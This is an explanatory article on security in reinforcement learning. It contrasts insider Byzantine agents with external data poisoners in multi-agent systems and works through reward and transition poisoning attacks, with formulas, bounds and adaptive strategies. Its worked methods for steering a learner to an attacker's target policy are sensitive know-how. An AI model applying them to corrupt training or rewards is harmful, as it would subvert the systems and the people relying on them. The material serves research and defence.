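# Insider attacks by participating agents compared with external data poisoning in reinforcement learning

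## How agents learn from rewards, alone and together

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. Engineers use it to control robots and manage traffic, and AI companies use it to train language models. Because the agent's only goal is the reward and it knows its surroundings only through its data, anyone who can falsify either one can change what it learns. An external poisoner tampers with the rewards or records that an agent receives. When several agents learn together, one of them can also attack as an insider by misinforming the others or acting against them.

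### One robot

Suppose that five robots carry parcels from warehouse shelves to a loading dock and have to learn good routes. For one of them, robot 3, the *state* is everything that matters to its next choice: where it stands, what it carries and which aisles are blocked. At each step it takes an *action*, such as turning into aisle 7 or waiting. The warehouse then moves to a new state. This *transition* is partly random, because an aisle that is usually clear may be occupied. The robot also receives a *reward*, which is a single number. It might get +10 for a delivered parcel and −1 for every step, so that short routes score higher.

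A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of the set of states, the set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the rule that sets the rewards. "Markov" refers to the assumption that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The state therefore has to include anything from the past that still affects what happens next.

A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a probability for each action. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward. Some researchers add up the rewards over an episode of fixed length, such as one delivery run. Others let the run continue forever and discount later rewards, multiplying each by one more factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1. The *value function* V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. A state can have a high value even when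 its immediate reward is low. For example, the robot receives a reward of −1 at a junction, as it does at every other step, but the junction's value is high if the dock lies just beyond it.

Many current algorithms split the learner into an actor and a critic. The actor holds the policy and picks the actions. The critic holds an estimate of the value function and, as *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes the arrangement, sends the actor feedback in the form of a temporal-difference error:

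δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the robot left, s′ is the state it reached, and r is the reward it received for the step. V(s) is the critic's prediction of future reward before the step. The revised prediction after the step, r + γV(s′), adds the reward received to the critic's estimate of later rewards, discounted by γ. The error δ is the revised prediction minus the original. When δ is positive, the step went better than expected, so the critic raises V(s) by a small fraction of δ and the actor makes the action more likely in that state. When δ is negative, both make the opposite change.

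A small change in reward can mislead such a learner. Suppose the critic values robot 3's present junction at 6 and the far end of aisle 7 at 8, with γ = 0.9. If the robot takes aisle 7 and receives −1, then δ = −1 + 7.2 − 6 = 0.2, and aisle 7 becomes slightly more likely. If the reward is changed to −3, the error becomes −1.8, and the robot learns to avoid an aisle it had reason to prefer. The critic also lowers its value for the junction. That value enters the formula as V(s′) the next time the robot arrives there from somewhere else, so the effect of a false reward spreads backward along the route.

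*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the use of temporal-difference errors in much of modern practice. One of its examples is PPO, a widely used training algorithm that often uses these errors to estimate how good an action was.

### Learning online and offline

So far robot 3 has learned *online*, by repeatedly acting, observing the result and updating. In *offline* learning, it gets a fixed dataset, such as last year's route logs, and must learn a policy from it without driving anywhere. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that this is harder because the logs do not show what untried actions would have led to, and the learner cannot try them to find out.

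The same limit matters for security, because an offline learner cannot visit aisle 7 to check a false entry about it in the dataset. An online learner can, and accurate rewards may eventually correct what it learned from false ones. But a robot that has learned to avoid aisle 7 stops collecting evidence about it, so early corruption can also affect the data collected later.

Researchers usually judge offline learning by how far the value of the final policy falls short of the best possible. For online learning, they usually measure *regret*, the total return lost over training relative to the best policy, because mistakes made along the way also count. If the best policy is worth 6 per run, and the policies robot 3 uses on its first three runs are worth 2, 4 and 6, its regret over those runs is 4 + 2 + 0 = 6.

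### Five robots

The simplest way for agents to learn together is to pool their experience on a server. In *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) study a setting where each agent works in its own copy of the same MDP and reports what it observes to a server, which computes a policy for all of them. Warehouse robots would fit this setting if each had an identical warehouse to itself. In the offline version, the agents send existing logs instead of exploring. Because the agents never interact, a bad one can harm the others only through its reports.

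In *federated learning*, each robot keeps its own records and uses them to compute an update to a shared set of parameters, the numbers that define the model. The server combines the updates. It never receives the rewards behind an update, which protects privacy but leaves the server with less information for checking the update.

Other systems have no server. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) contrasts designs that have a central coordinator, such as federated learning, with networks in which each agent communicates only with its neighbours. *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) sets out a learning algorithm for such a network. In the warehouse version, each robot sees the whole floor and every robot's actions but only its own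 reward, while the team aims to maximise the average of all five rewards. Each robot therefore keeps a critic for the team and an estimate of the team-average reward. At every step, it adjusts both using its own reward. It also updates its actor, using a temporal-difference error calculated with the estimated team reward instead of its own. It then sends the parameters of the critic and the reward estimate to its neighbours.

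In the final step, called the *consensus step*, each robot replaces its parameters with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'. Repeating this step enough times spreads information about every robot's rewards across the network, even though no robot shares the rewards themselves.

It also opens a second way to produce the error from the earlier example. Suppose each critic is a table with one entry per junction, and robot 3 averages its entry for the far end of aisle 7 equally with those of robots 2 and 4. Robots 2 and 3 hold the value 8 and robot 4 sends 1.4, so robot 3 ends up with 5.8. If robot 3 correctly estimates the team reward as −1, its next trip down the aisle gives δ = −1 + 5.22 − 6 = −1.78. This is almost the same error that the false reward of −3 produced, even though nobody changed a reward.

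Finally, the robots may work on one floor. The next state and each robot's reward then depend on the actions of all five robots together. Murphy describes two ways an agent can handle this. It can treat the other agents as part of its environment, or it can try to learn their policies and reason about them. A robot that does the former can't tell another robot blocking aisle 7 from a badly laid-out warehouse. Robots that share a floor often exchange messages too, and Figura, Lin and colleagues consider agents that do harm through both the shared environment and their messages.

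### From the sensor to the policy

In the consensus network on a shared floor, Robot 3 sets a parcel down at the dock, a scanner registers the delivery, and a reward of +10 goes to the robot's policy.

| Point on the path | What could go wrong there | Who could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| The delivery itself | A blocked aisle delays robot 3, which earns less; every record of this is true | Another robot on the floor, or an outsider able to obstruct the aisle |
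| The dock scanner | The scanner misses the parcel, or registers one that never came | An outsider with access to the scanner |
| The link from scanner to robot | The +10 arrives as 0 | An outsider on the network |
| The stored record | Somebody edits, deletes or invents runs | An outsider with access to the store; robot 3, for its own entries |
| The update inside robot 3 | Robot 3 trains on a reward of its own choosing | Whoever controls robot 3 |
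| The message to the neighbours | False parameters go out, perhaps different ones to each neighbour | Robot 3, or an outsider who hijacks the link |
| The consensus step | A neighbour's false value drags the average, or a robot skips the averaging | Any participating robot |
| The new policy | Robot 3 disregards what it has learned and drives as it likes | Whoever controls robot 3 |

With a server in place of the network, the averaging happens at the server, and whoever controls the server controls the result for everyone.

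Outsiders' opportunities to attack come mostly early on the path and participants' mostly late, though an outsider who takes over robot 4 can do everything robot 4 could. The case in the top row is especially difficult for a defender. Robot 3 learns to avoid a good aisle even though the scanner works, the link is secure and the log is accurate, so no data integrity check will find anything.

### Threat models and the word "Byzantine"

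A learner can be attacked in many ways, so a claim that it is secure means little without a *threat model*, which describes what the attacker controls, knows and wants, and what limits the attacker. In the model of Chen and colleagues, the attackers control a share α of the agents, may collude and may report any amount of invented data. The model assumes no particular aim, so the guarantee has to hold whatever the attackers want. For online learning with m agents, the guarantee requires α to be at most ⅓(1 − 1/m), which is about 0.27 for five robots and so allows one false robot but not two.

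Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta give their attacker far fewer powers. Exactly one agent is malicious, and it sends the same values to all its neighbours, skips the consensus step, and pursues a specific objective of its own. The two groups make different assumptions because this one set out to demonstrate an attack, which is more worrying if it needs few powers, while the other set out to demonstrate a defence, which is more valuable if it withstands an attacker with many.

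The most demanding of the common threat models, the Byzantine model, takes its name from distributed computing. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) imagines divisions of the Byzantine army camped around an enemy city. Their generals must agree on a plan and can communicate only by messenger, but some are traitors, who may send different messages to different colleagues. Suppose there are a commander and two lieutenants, and the first lieutenant is ordered to attack but hears from the second that the commander said "retreat". The first lieutenant cannot tell from the messages which of the other two is lying. Lamport and colleagues showed that with ordinary messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreement only if more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal. With signed messages that nobody can forge, they can agree regardless of the number of traitors.

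Before the problem had its current name, Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that a system generally needs 3n + 1 processors to tolerate n faulty ones. Lamport later wrote that the main reason for the 1982 paper was to give the problem its new name. He had noticed how much attention the dining philosophers problem received because of its story. His generals were Albanian at first, until a colleague, Jack Goldberg, pointed out that Albanians outside Albania might object.

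In multi-agent learning, a *Byzantine agent* is an insider that researchers assume can send or do anything, has access to what the others send, and can collude. Figura, Lin and colleagues define it as an agent that sends arbitrary and generally different information to each neighbour and follows an arbitrary policy in the environment. It need not be malicious. The term comes from the Byzantine generals problem, in which the generals stood for computer components, and a robot with a failing memory chip can count as Byzantine just as a hijacked one can.

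In the version with ordinary messages, Lamport and colleagues assume that every message arrives as sent and that the receiver knows who sent it. So even in this worst case, a traitor can lie about what he heard, but he cannot alter a message between two loyal generals or pass off his own as someone else's. An external poisoner with write access to the warehouse's shared log has neither restriction, and can rewrite the honest robots' records while leaving their names on them.

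## What separates an insider from an external poisoner

An insider and an external poisoner differ in what each can tamper with. Figura and colleagues, presenting their attack on a consensus network, instead distinguished them by membership. They noted that most work on poisoning concerns an external agent that changes the data or rewards, whereas in their network "a participating agent itself is malicious". This distinction works for their study, in which the single attacker clearly belonged to the network. It is harder to apply when an outsider hijacks a robot, or when a robot's owner follows every rule but shows its sensors something false.

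### The definitions

An *external poisoner* takes no part in the learning but alters the rewards, transitions, actions or stored data that learners receive. An *insider* is an agent that has a recognised role in the learning system but pursues a hostile goal or deviates from the protocol, the procedure that every participant is supposed to run.

Let x be everything robot 3 receives in one step, including the state, its reward and its neighbours' messages. Let P be the protocol, so that an honest robot 3 outputs P(x), a message and an action. If an external poisoner replaces x with a false x̃, robot 3 still follows P and outputs P(x̃). If robot 3 is an insider, it can output any y, including one that P would not produce from any input.

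The external poisoner can also interfere after the calculation. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers attackers who sit between a learner and its environment and change any combination of the state, the learner's observation of it, the action and the reward. In an action attack, robot 3 chooses aisle 7, the attacker sends it down aisle 5, and robot 3 records the result under aisle 7.

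A neighbour often cannot tell which attack it faces. When robot 4 told its neighbours that the far end of aisle 7 had a value of 1.4, it may have made the number up. Or an external attacker may have spent a week lowering robot 4's rewards in that aisle, in which case the protocol required it to send 1.4.

Research on distributed learning uses similar terms for a different distinction. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) compares Byzantine failures with data poisoning, and both affect f of the n workers that train a model together. Byzantine workers have all the powers of the Byzantine agents described earlier. Poisoned workers follow the protocol, but on local datasets that an adversary built before training began. In the notation above, a Byzantine worker sends any y, while a poisoned worker sends P(x̃) with x̃ fixed in advance.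 Because both are participants, a theorem that separates them does not automatically apply to an outsider with access to everyone's rewards.

### Six features

The table shows the usual case. In the fourth row, a *source label* is a trustworthy record of which participant supplied which data or message.

| Feature | External poisoner | Insider |
|---|---|---|
| Channel it controls | Rewards, transitions, actions or stored data, on the way to or from a learner | Its own messages, updates and actions |
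| Learners it reaches | Every learner whose data it can alter, possibly all of them | Its neighbours, its server and whoever shares its environment; others through them |
| Usual limit | An attack budget, such as the total size of the changes, or ε, the share of data it may alter | α, the share of participants that are malicious |
| Whether the harm leads back to a source | Rarely, because false records carry honest learners' names | Often, if source labels are sound |
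| Whether it adapts during training | Only with access to a live signal | Usually, because it takes part in every round |
| Policy and goal of its own | A goal, but no policy in the environment | Both |

The two limits measure different things. Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, charge their external attacker for every alteration it makes. The cost adds up, over all episodes, steps and agents,

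1[ã ≠ a] + |r̃ − r|

where a is the action the agent chose, r is the reward it earned, and ã and r̃ are what the attacker put in their place. The first term is 1 if the attacker changed the action and 0 if it did not. Redirecting robot 3 once and cutting robot 2's reward by 0.5 therefore costs 1.5. The attacker may spread its changes over as many robots as it likes. A limit on α works the other way round: it caps the number of bad robots and lets each of them do its worst.

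Suppose each of the five robots supplies a fifth of the data. If one robot is malicious, α = 0.2, and it can falsify only its own records, a fifth of the total. An external poisoner with ε = 0.2 can falsify the same number of records but spread them evenly across all five robots, leaving no robot with a clean log.

Researchers do not always keep to the usual limits. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an outsider tampers with what agents observe, but only for a fixed number of agents, so its limit resembles α. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) does the reverse and gives an insider a budget. The attacker controls the agent that the victim trains alongside, and is penalised more the further that agent's behaviour strays from normal.

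An attacker's ability to adapt depends more on live access than on being a participant. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) includes an external attacker that picks each false reward based on the victim's past behaviour. In Boudou and colleagues' model, a poisoned worker is a participant but must commit to its false data before the first round. By contrast, the compromised agents in *When to Intervene?* (2026) first compute the honest update, then decide whether to replace it in that round.

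The literature does not support the claim that insiders know more than outsiders. The agents in *When to Intervene?* receive the shared model but see only their own experience and past updates, not the other agents' updates or how the server combines them. The outsider in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* sees the global state and knows the victims' algorithms. Liu and Lai give their outsider three levels of knowledge. In the white-box setting, it knows the environment completely. In the gray-box setting, it knows neither the environment nor the agents' algorithm, but it knows which policy it wants them to learn. In the black-box setting, it has only its own reward function and must discover which policy would maximise it.

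The two can also have the same goal. Liu and Lai note that their attacker's reward function could be the total reward of some chosen group of agents, which is what a selfish clique inside the system would want. The difference is that the outsider has no policy in the environment. It carries no parcels and takes up no floor space, so it cannot harm robot 3 by standing in its way.

### Seven hard cases

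*Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Rathi and Etesami, 2023) gives the example of someone who buys an internet-connected device that takes part in federated learning and feeds its sensors false signals. In the basic version, the device trains honestly on observations that the attacker has shifted by a limited amount. The server receives only the submitted models, so it can't check the observations behind them. The attack uses the channel of external poisoning, because the device submits P(x̃), the result of honest training on corrupted observations. But the attacker is an insider who uses only a poisoner's methods, since they hold a recognised place in the system, use it for a hostile purpose and corrupt nobody else's data directly.

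Liu and Lai's attacker is a very powerful external poisoner. It sits between all the agents and their environment, where it observes every state, action and reward and can override any agent's action. It is still external because each agent follows the protocol when choosing actions and has no information about the interference.

An outsider who hijacks an honest robot counts as an insider, because the hijacker has the same powers as an owner who turns against the team. Researchers on fault tolerance have long treated the two alike. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) lists security compromise among the causes of Byzantine behaviour. *BARD-MARL* (2026), which deals with traffic signals, calls an agent Byzantine when an attack corrupts what that agent observes or does. Whoever is behind the attack, its defence is to score every agent for suspicion,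 and it can cut the communication links to those it flags.

Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study nearly the reverse of a hijacking. Every agent follows the protocol, but an attacker can alter or drop up to F messages in transit at each time step. To the neighbour that receives it, a message from robot 4 that was altered in transit looks the same as a false one that robot 4 sent. But robot 4 is not compromised, and its true message may still arrive by another route. Since no participant misbehaves, this attacker is an external poisoner, although it acts on the channel that insiders normally use.

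Companies train language models partly on human raters' judgements of the models' answers. A rater who mislabels on purpose corrupts the reward, as an external poisoner would, but does so from a recognised role and against instructions. In *Defining the Insider Threat*, Bishop and Gates (2008) define an insider by access to a particular resource, and allow for degrees. If the worry is that printed documents will leave the building, the janitor is an insider and remote employees are not. Similarly, the rater is an insider with respect to some of the labels and an outsider with respect to the model's parameters.

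An opponent in a game is harder to classify. Mohammadi and colleagues describe earlier work by Gleave and others, in which the attacker controls one player in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The opponent breaks no rules and counts as an insider only because its goal is hostile. Taken literally, that standard would make every chess opponent an insider. The set-up used by Mohammadi and colleagues suggests a better test. They give the attacker's agent a default policy, which it would follow if nobody interfered, and treat any departure from that policy as the attack. Under this test, an opponent that plays its ordinary game to win is not an attacker, even if the victim loses. The test works only where someone can specify the opponent's default policy.

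Last comes the selfish agent that means no harm. In the network of Figura and colleagues, an honest robot tries to maximise the expected discounted sum of the team's average reward,

E[Σₜ γᵗ · (1/N) Σᵢ rⁱₜ₊₁]

where N is the number of robots and i runs over all of them. The adversary, robot j, maximises

E[Σₜ γᵗ rʲₜ₊₁]

which is simply its own return. Other robots' losses appear nowhere in this objective, so the mathematics would be the same for a saboteur and for a robot whose owner wanted more deliveries. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also starts from self-interest. After training a cooperative team, it replaces one member with an agent that cares only about its own reward. If the agents compete for a limited pool of rewards, the paper expects the newcomer to learn to send false information.

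A selfish agent that breaks the protocol is therefore an insider, though α may be a poor way to limit the danger. Aiyer and colleagues explain that the Byzantine model needs a cap on the number of bad participants, and that no cap is credible when every participant might gain by cheating, so they separate Byzantine participants from rational ones, which deviate only when they benefit. Their system tolerates Byzantine participants as long as they make up less than a third of the total, even if all the rest are rational, because it gives rational participants an incentive to be honest. But rational participants that collude count as Byzantine, so the guarantee can fail if too many collude.

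### Person, control or trace

At least three criteria can distinguish an insider from an external poisoner: who is behind the attack, what the attacker controls, and whether a defender can trace the attack's influence to one source. All three give the same classification in only two of the seven cases.

| Case | Who is behind it | What it controls | Whether it is traceable | Under the definitions |
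|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer who deceives a device's sensors | Insider | External | Insider | Insider |
| Attacker between all agents and the environment | External | External | External | External poisoner |
| Outsider who hijacks a robot | External | Insider | Insider | Insider |
| Outsider who alters messages in transit | External | Insider | External | External poisoner |
| Rater who mislabels on purpose | Insider | External | Insider if labels carry names, otherwise external | Insider |
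| Opponent in a game | Unclear | Insider | Insider | Insider, if it departs from ordinary play to harm the victim |
| Selfish agent that breaks the protocol | Insider | Insider | Insider | Insider |

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) argues that operators need to know where the intent behind an attack came from, even when the damage looks identical. They may need to tighten access controls if a human directed the agent, but they should redesign the reward if the agent learned the behaviour from a badly designed one. A learning algorithm can't observe intent, however, so no defence inside the algorithm can depend on it.

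For theorems, the criterion that matters is control, because what an attacker can force depends on which numbers it can change, by how much and when, whether or not it is an insider. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks largely this way. Any attacker that inserts or modifies training samples commits data poisoning. One that controls the model or its parameters, for example by sending malicious updates in federated learning, commits model poisoning. This puts the deceived device in the same category as the tampered scanner, which is right about the mechanism but obscures the fact that a server could expel the device, while the scanner case involves no participant to expel.

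Traceability captures that difference, and in the table it matches the definitions almost everywhere because sources are usually identified through a recognised role. The exception is a rater whose labels are anonymous. The weakness of traceability is that it depends on record-keeping as well as on the attacker. If the company starts storing names with labels, the rater becomes traceable without having changed.

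Names can also be misleading, because one person could enrol under many identities. To prevent this, Aiyer and colleagues assume that a trusted authority controls who joins and ties each member to one cryptographic key. Even then, only some misconduct can be proved. If a member signs a promise to store a file and later signs a reply containing the wrong data, the two messages together are proof that it broke the promise. If it fails to send a message, the only evidence is the intended recipient's claim. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a newer problem, which is that many AI agents run on the credentials of a person or service, so when several pass a task along, the logs may not show which of them did what.

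The terms "insider" and "external poisoner" are useful for naming an attacker's role, but they do not indicate how dangerous an attack is. To assess the danger, a threat model has to specify control and traceability separately, because control determines what the attacker can force and traceability determines what a defender can do about it.

### When the attack happens, and what it is for

Either attacker can act during training or after deployment. If robot 5 blocks aisle 7 while robot 3 is learning, robot 3 may go on avoiding the aisle long after robot 5 has left. If robot 5 blocks the aisle after robot 3's policy has been fixed, deliveries suffer only until robot 5 moves. Mohammadi and colleagues' own attack takes place during training and changes what the victim learns. The attack they attribute to Gleave and others targets a deployed victim that has finished training. NIST notes that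 backdoor attacks need access at both stages, because the attacker plants a hidden trigger during training and then has to present it to the finished model.

Training-time and test-time attacks are harder to distinguish when a system keeps learning in use. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* covers models that adapt to the rewards they have seen so far in a task without changing their parameters. A false reward at test time can therefore mislead the model much as poisoned training data would. An attack can also take place during the attacker's training but after the victims' training has ended. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the selfish agent learns while its team-mates' parameters stay fixed, so for the victims the attack comes after deployment.

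Attackers also differ in their goals. Some want the learner to perform badly and have no preference among bad policies. *When to Intervene?* measures their success as the return of the policy that clean training would have produced minus the return of the attacked policy. Others want to install a particular behaviour, called a *target policy*. Liu and Lai measure their success by how often the agents depart from the target, and Ma and colleagues by the distance between the learned policy and the target. Figura and colleagues' adversary falls between the two, since it promotes an objective but does not aim for a particular policy.

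A defence that limits the loss of reward can still fail to stop the attacker from reaching its goal. Suppose the best policy earns a reward of 6 per run, and an attacker wants the robots to avoid aisle 7, where a competitor's goods are stored. If the detour reduces the reward by only 0.1 per run, a defence that guarantees a loss below 0.5 still meets its guarantee, even though the attacker has fully achieved its goal.

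## How an external poisoner steers a learner

Suppose a competitor wants robot 3 to stay out of aisle 7 and gains access to the robot's stored route log. The competitor could rewrite every reward in the log, but large changes are easy to notice. The competitor therefore faces the optimisation problem of finding the smallest change to the rewards that makes the target policy, which avoids aisle 7, look best.

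### The smallest change that works

In the simplest case, the robot makes one choice and nothing follows from it. The log contains one trip through aisle 7, which paid 1.0, and one through aisle 5, which paid 0.5. The attacker wants aisle 5 to win by at least 0.1, so that a tie or a rounding error cannot spoil the attack. If x and y are the false rewards for aisles 7 and 5, the attacker has to

minimise √((x − 1.0)² + (y − 0.5)²) subject to y ≥ x + 0.1

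Aisle 5's reward starts 0.5 below aisle 7's and must finish 0.1 above it, so the attacker has to change the two rewards by a total of 0.6. If it measures the overall change as the square root of the sum of squares, splitting the 0.6 evenly keeps that measure smallest, because squaring gives large changes more weight. Aisle 7 drops to 0.7, aisle 5 rises to 0.8, and the overall change is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42. If the attacker instead adds up the absolute changes, the total is 0.6 however it divides them, so it can alter just one record.

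A real log contains many trips, and the robot averages the rewards for each aisle. With nine trips through aisle 7 and one through aisle 5, the smallest attack, measured by Euclidean distance, lowers each of the nine rewards by 0.06 and raises the single one by 0.54. An attacker can distort the robot's estimate of a rarely tried action with small changes to the log, because one false record moves that action's average a long way.

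When there are several states, the reward in one state also affects the value of every state that leads to it. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) works out the attack for this case. The victim learns offline by estimating transition probabilities and average rewards from a log, then computing the best policy for the estimated MDP. The attacker has the whole log and knows how the victim learns, but changes only the rewards.

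Let r⁰ be the list of true rewards, r the list of false ones, and π†(s) the action the attacker wants in state s. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the target policy afterwards. The attacker minimises ‖r − r⁰‖, the size of the change, subject to three conditions:

- R(s, a) = the average false reward recorded for action a in state s
- Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Q(s′, π†(s′)), summing over next states s′
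- Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + η, for every state s and every other action a

The first two conditions reproduce the victim's calculation, and the third requires the target action to beat every other action by the margin η in every state. All three are linear in the unknowns, so the problem is convex and standard software finds the best solution.

A solution exists for every target policy. To prove this, Ma, Sun and colleagues start from the action values the attacker would like, η for each target action and 0 for every other, and work backwards to the rewards that produce them. These rewards are (1 − γ)η for target actions and −γη for the rest. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the poisoned log contains a reward of 0.01 for each target action and −0.09 for any other, and a learner trained on it learns the target policy, whatever that policy and the transitions are.

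That construction rarely makes the smallest change that would work. Let D be the largest lead that any rival action has over the target action in the clean data, plus the margin. Ma, Sun and colleagues proved that the largest single change the attacker needs lies between ½(1 − γ)D and ½(1 + γ)D. In the aisle example, D is 0.6 and nothing follows the choice, so γ is effectively 0 and both limits equal the 0.3 found above. With γ = 0.9, the limits are far apart, at 0.05D and 0.95D. The attacker can calculate D from the clean log and so estimate the size of the change in advance.

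The changes in the 2019 experiments were often small. In a grid maze, the attacker sent an agent to a different exit by changing a list of rewards by 0.38, measured as Euclidean distance, when the list's total size was 11.09. A simulated vehicle learned from a log of 400 steps, and a change of 0.73, against a total size of 112.94, moved its destination. The feasibility result is more limited for the vehicle because its learner assumes that costs are a quadratic function of position, speed and force, so the attacker can teach only policies that are optimal for some cost function of that form.

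### False transitions

An attacker can also lie about where actions lead, for example by editing the log so that some trips down aisle 7 end in a blocked corner instead of at the junction near the dock. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker change rewards and transitions together, and penalizes each kind of change separately. The attacker must keep at least a small fraction of every original transition probability.

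Whether the attacker should alter transitions or rewards depends on how much the states differ in value. Suppose the junction is worth 8 under the target policy, the corner is worth 2 and γ is 0.9. Moving a probability of 0.1 from the junction to the corner lowers the value of taking aisle 7 by 0.9 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.54. This counts as a change of 0.2, because one probability falls by 0.1 and another rises by 0.1. In their simulations, Rakhsha and colleagues weight changes in probability by 1 and changes in reward by 3. With those weights, the false transitions are an attack of size 0.2, while cutting the reward by 0.54 would be one of size 1.62.

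If the junction and the corner had the same value, the false transitions would achieve nothing. An attack that changes only transitions can therefore be impossible, since the most it can do is make an action appear to lead to the worst state. In a simulated chain of four states, this attack failed once the required margin exceeded 0.75, whereas attacks that could change rewards always worked. Attacking rewards and transitions together could require much smaller changes than attacking either alone, but the joint problem is not convex and takes longer to solve. For a chain of 100 states, solving it took 273 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for rewards alone.

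### Attacking a learner as it learns

An attacker who edits a stored log does so once, but one who intercepts a live signal must alter rewards as they arrive, which changes the best strategy for keeping the total change small. Suppose robot 3 makes 10,000 trips. If the attacker reports 0.7 for aisle 7 and 0.8 for aisle 5, it changes every reward by 0.3, for a total of 3,000. If it leaves aisle 5 at 0.5 and reports 0.4 for aisle 7, it changes the reward by 0.6 on each trip through aisle 7 and leaves the others alone. The total is then only 30 if the robot tries aisle 7 on 50 trips.

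Rakhsha and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the attacker never alters the rewards or transitions of target actions, its average tampering per step falls towards zero against any learner whose regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. Such a learner soon gives up actions that look bad, and the attacker alters nothing when the learner takes a target action. So the faster an algorithm learns in an unaltered environment, the less tampering it takes to mislead it. Random exploration keeps the average up, and in the simulations it levelled off against a learner that never stopped exploring.

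If rewards have a fixed range, an attack that leaves the target actions alone can be impossible. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, require every reward, whether true or falsified, to lie between 0 and 1. In their example, which has two states and two steps per episode, the attacker wants the learner always to take action 1.

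| State | Action 1 (target) | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Pays 0.25 and stays | Pays 1 and moves to the second state |
| Second | Pays 0.6 and stays | Pays 1 and moves to the first state |

From the first state, the target policy earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Taking action 2 and then action 1 earns at least 0.6, because the second step alone earns 0.6 and the attacker cannot report a reward below 0 for the first. The target policy therefore never looks best to the learner. If rewards had no lower limit, the attacker could succeed by reporting −0.2 for action 2.

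Overriding actions alone gives the learner no reason to prefer the target policy. If the attacker carries out action 1 whenever the learner chooses action 2, the learner stays in the first state and earns 0.5 either way. But if the attacker also reports a reward of 0 for each override, choosing action 2 on the first step earns only 0 + 0.25. Rangi and colleagues proved that this combination can steer the learner to any target policy whose actions have positive average rewards. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total corruption it uses grows like √T over T episodes. No attack can reliably succeed with less, because at least one known algorithm still learns well when total corruption grows more slowly than √T.

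The failure of reward poisoning in this example depends on the rule that the attacker cannot change the rewards for target actions. If the attacker could report 0.31 instead of 0.25 for action 1 in the first state, the target policy would earn 0.62 and beat the alternative. The attacker would then have to change the reward by 0.06 every time the learner took action 1 in that state, for as long as training lasted. A fixed reward range can therefore increase the total change an attacker must make, but it cannot rule out reward poisoning, because an attacker willing to make that change can always report 1 for the target action and 0 for every other action.

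### Thresholds, and attacks that adapt

In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) let the attacker alter any number of rewards, but none by more than Δ. The victim uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of action values and updates one entry after each step. The victim usually takes the action with the highest value and sometimes a random one.

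Changing every reward by Δ shifts an action's value by at most Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ). The attacker can lower one action's value by at most this amount and raise another's by the same amount, so it cannot reverse a gap larger than 2Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, an attacker whose Δ is below 0.025 cannot reverse a gap of 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that an attack succeeds if Δ exceeds ½(1 + γ) times the largest gap it has to reverse. For a gap of 0.5, this threshold is 0.475, or 19 times the safe level. The theorems do not determine whether an attack can succeed when Δ is between those two levels.

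They calculated these thresholds for a chain of five states. The agent walks left or right, with a reward of -0.1 per move and 1 at the goal on the right. The attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall at the left end.

| Limit on each change | Result | Value for the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Below Δ₁ | The agent eventually learns the truly best policy | 0.0069 |
| Below Δ₂ | The attacker cannot keep the target policy in place | 0.0069 |
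| Above Δ₃ | A non-adaptive attack succeeds | 0.132 |
| Above Δ₄ | A fast adaptive attack succeeds | 1 |

A *non-adaptive* attack bases each false reward only on the current state, the action and the next state. This creates a fixed false environment, which the agent can take a very long time to learn. In a corridor where the agent's table favours turning back, for example, the agent reaches the far end only through an unbroken run of random moves forward. Each extra state makes such a run less likely by a constant factor, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of states.

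An *adaptive* attack also reads the agent's current table and uses false rewards to lead the agent where the attacker wants it. Zhang and colleagues' version begins with the target state farthest from the starting state. It rewards moves towards that target, teaches the agent the desired action there, and then repeats the process for the next target state without undoing the actions it has already taught.

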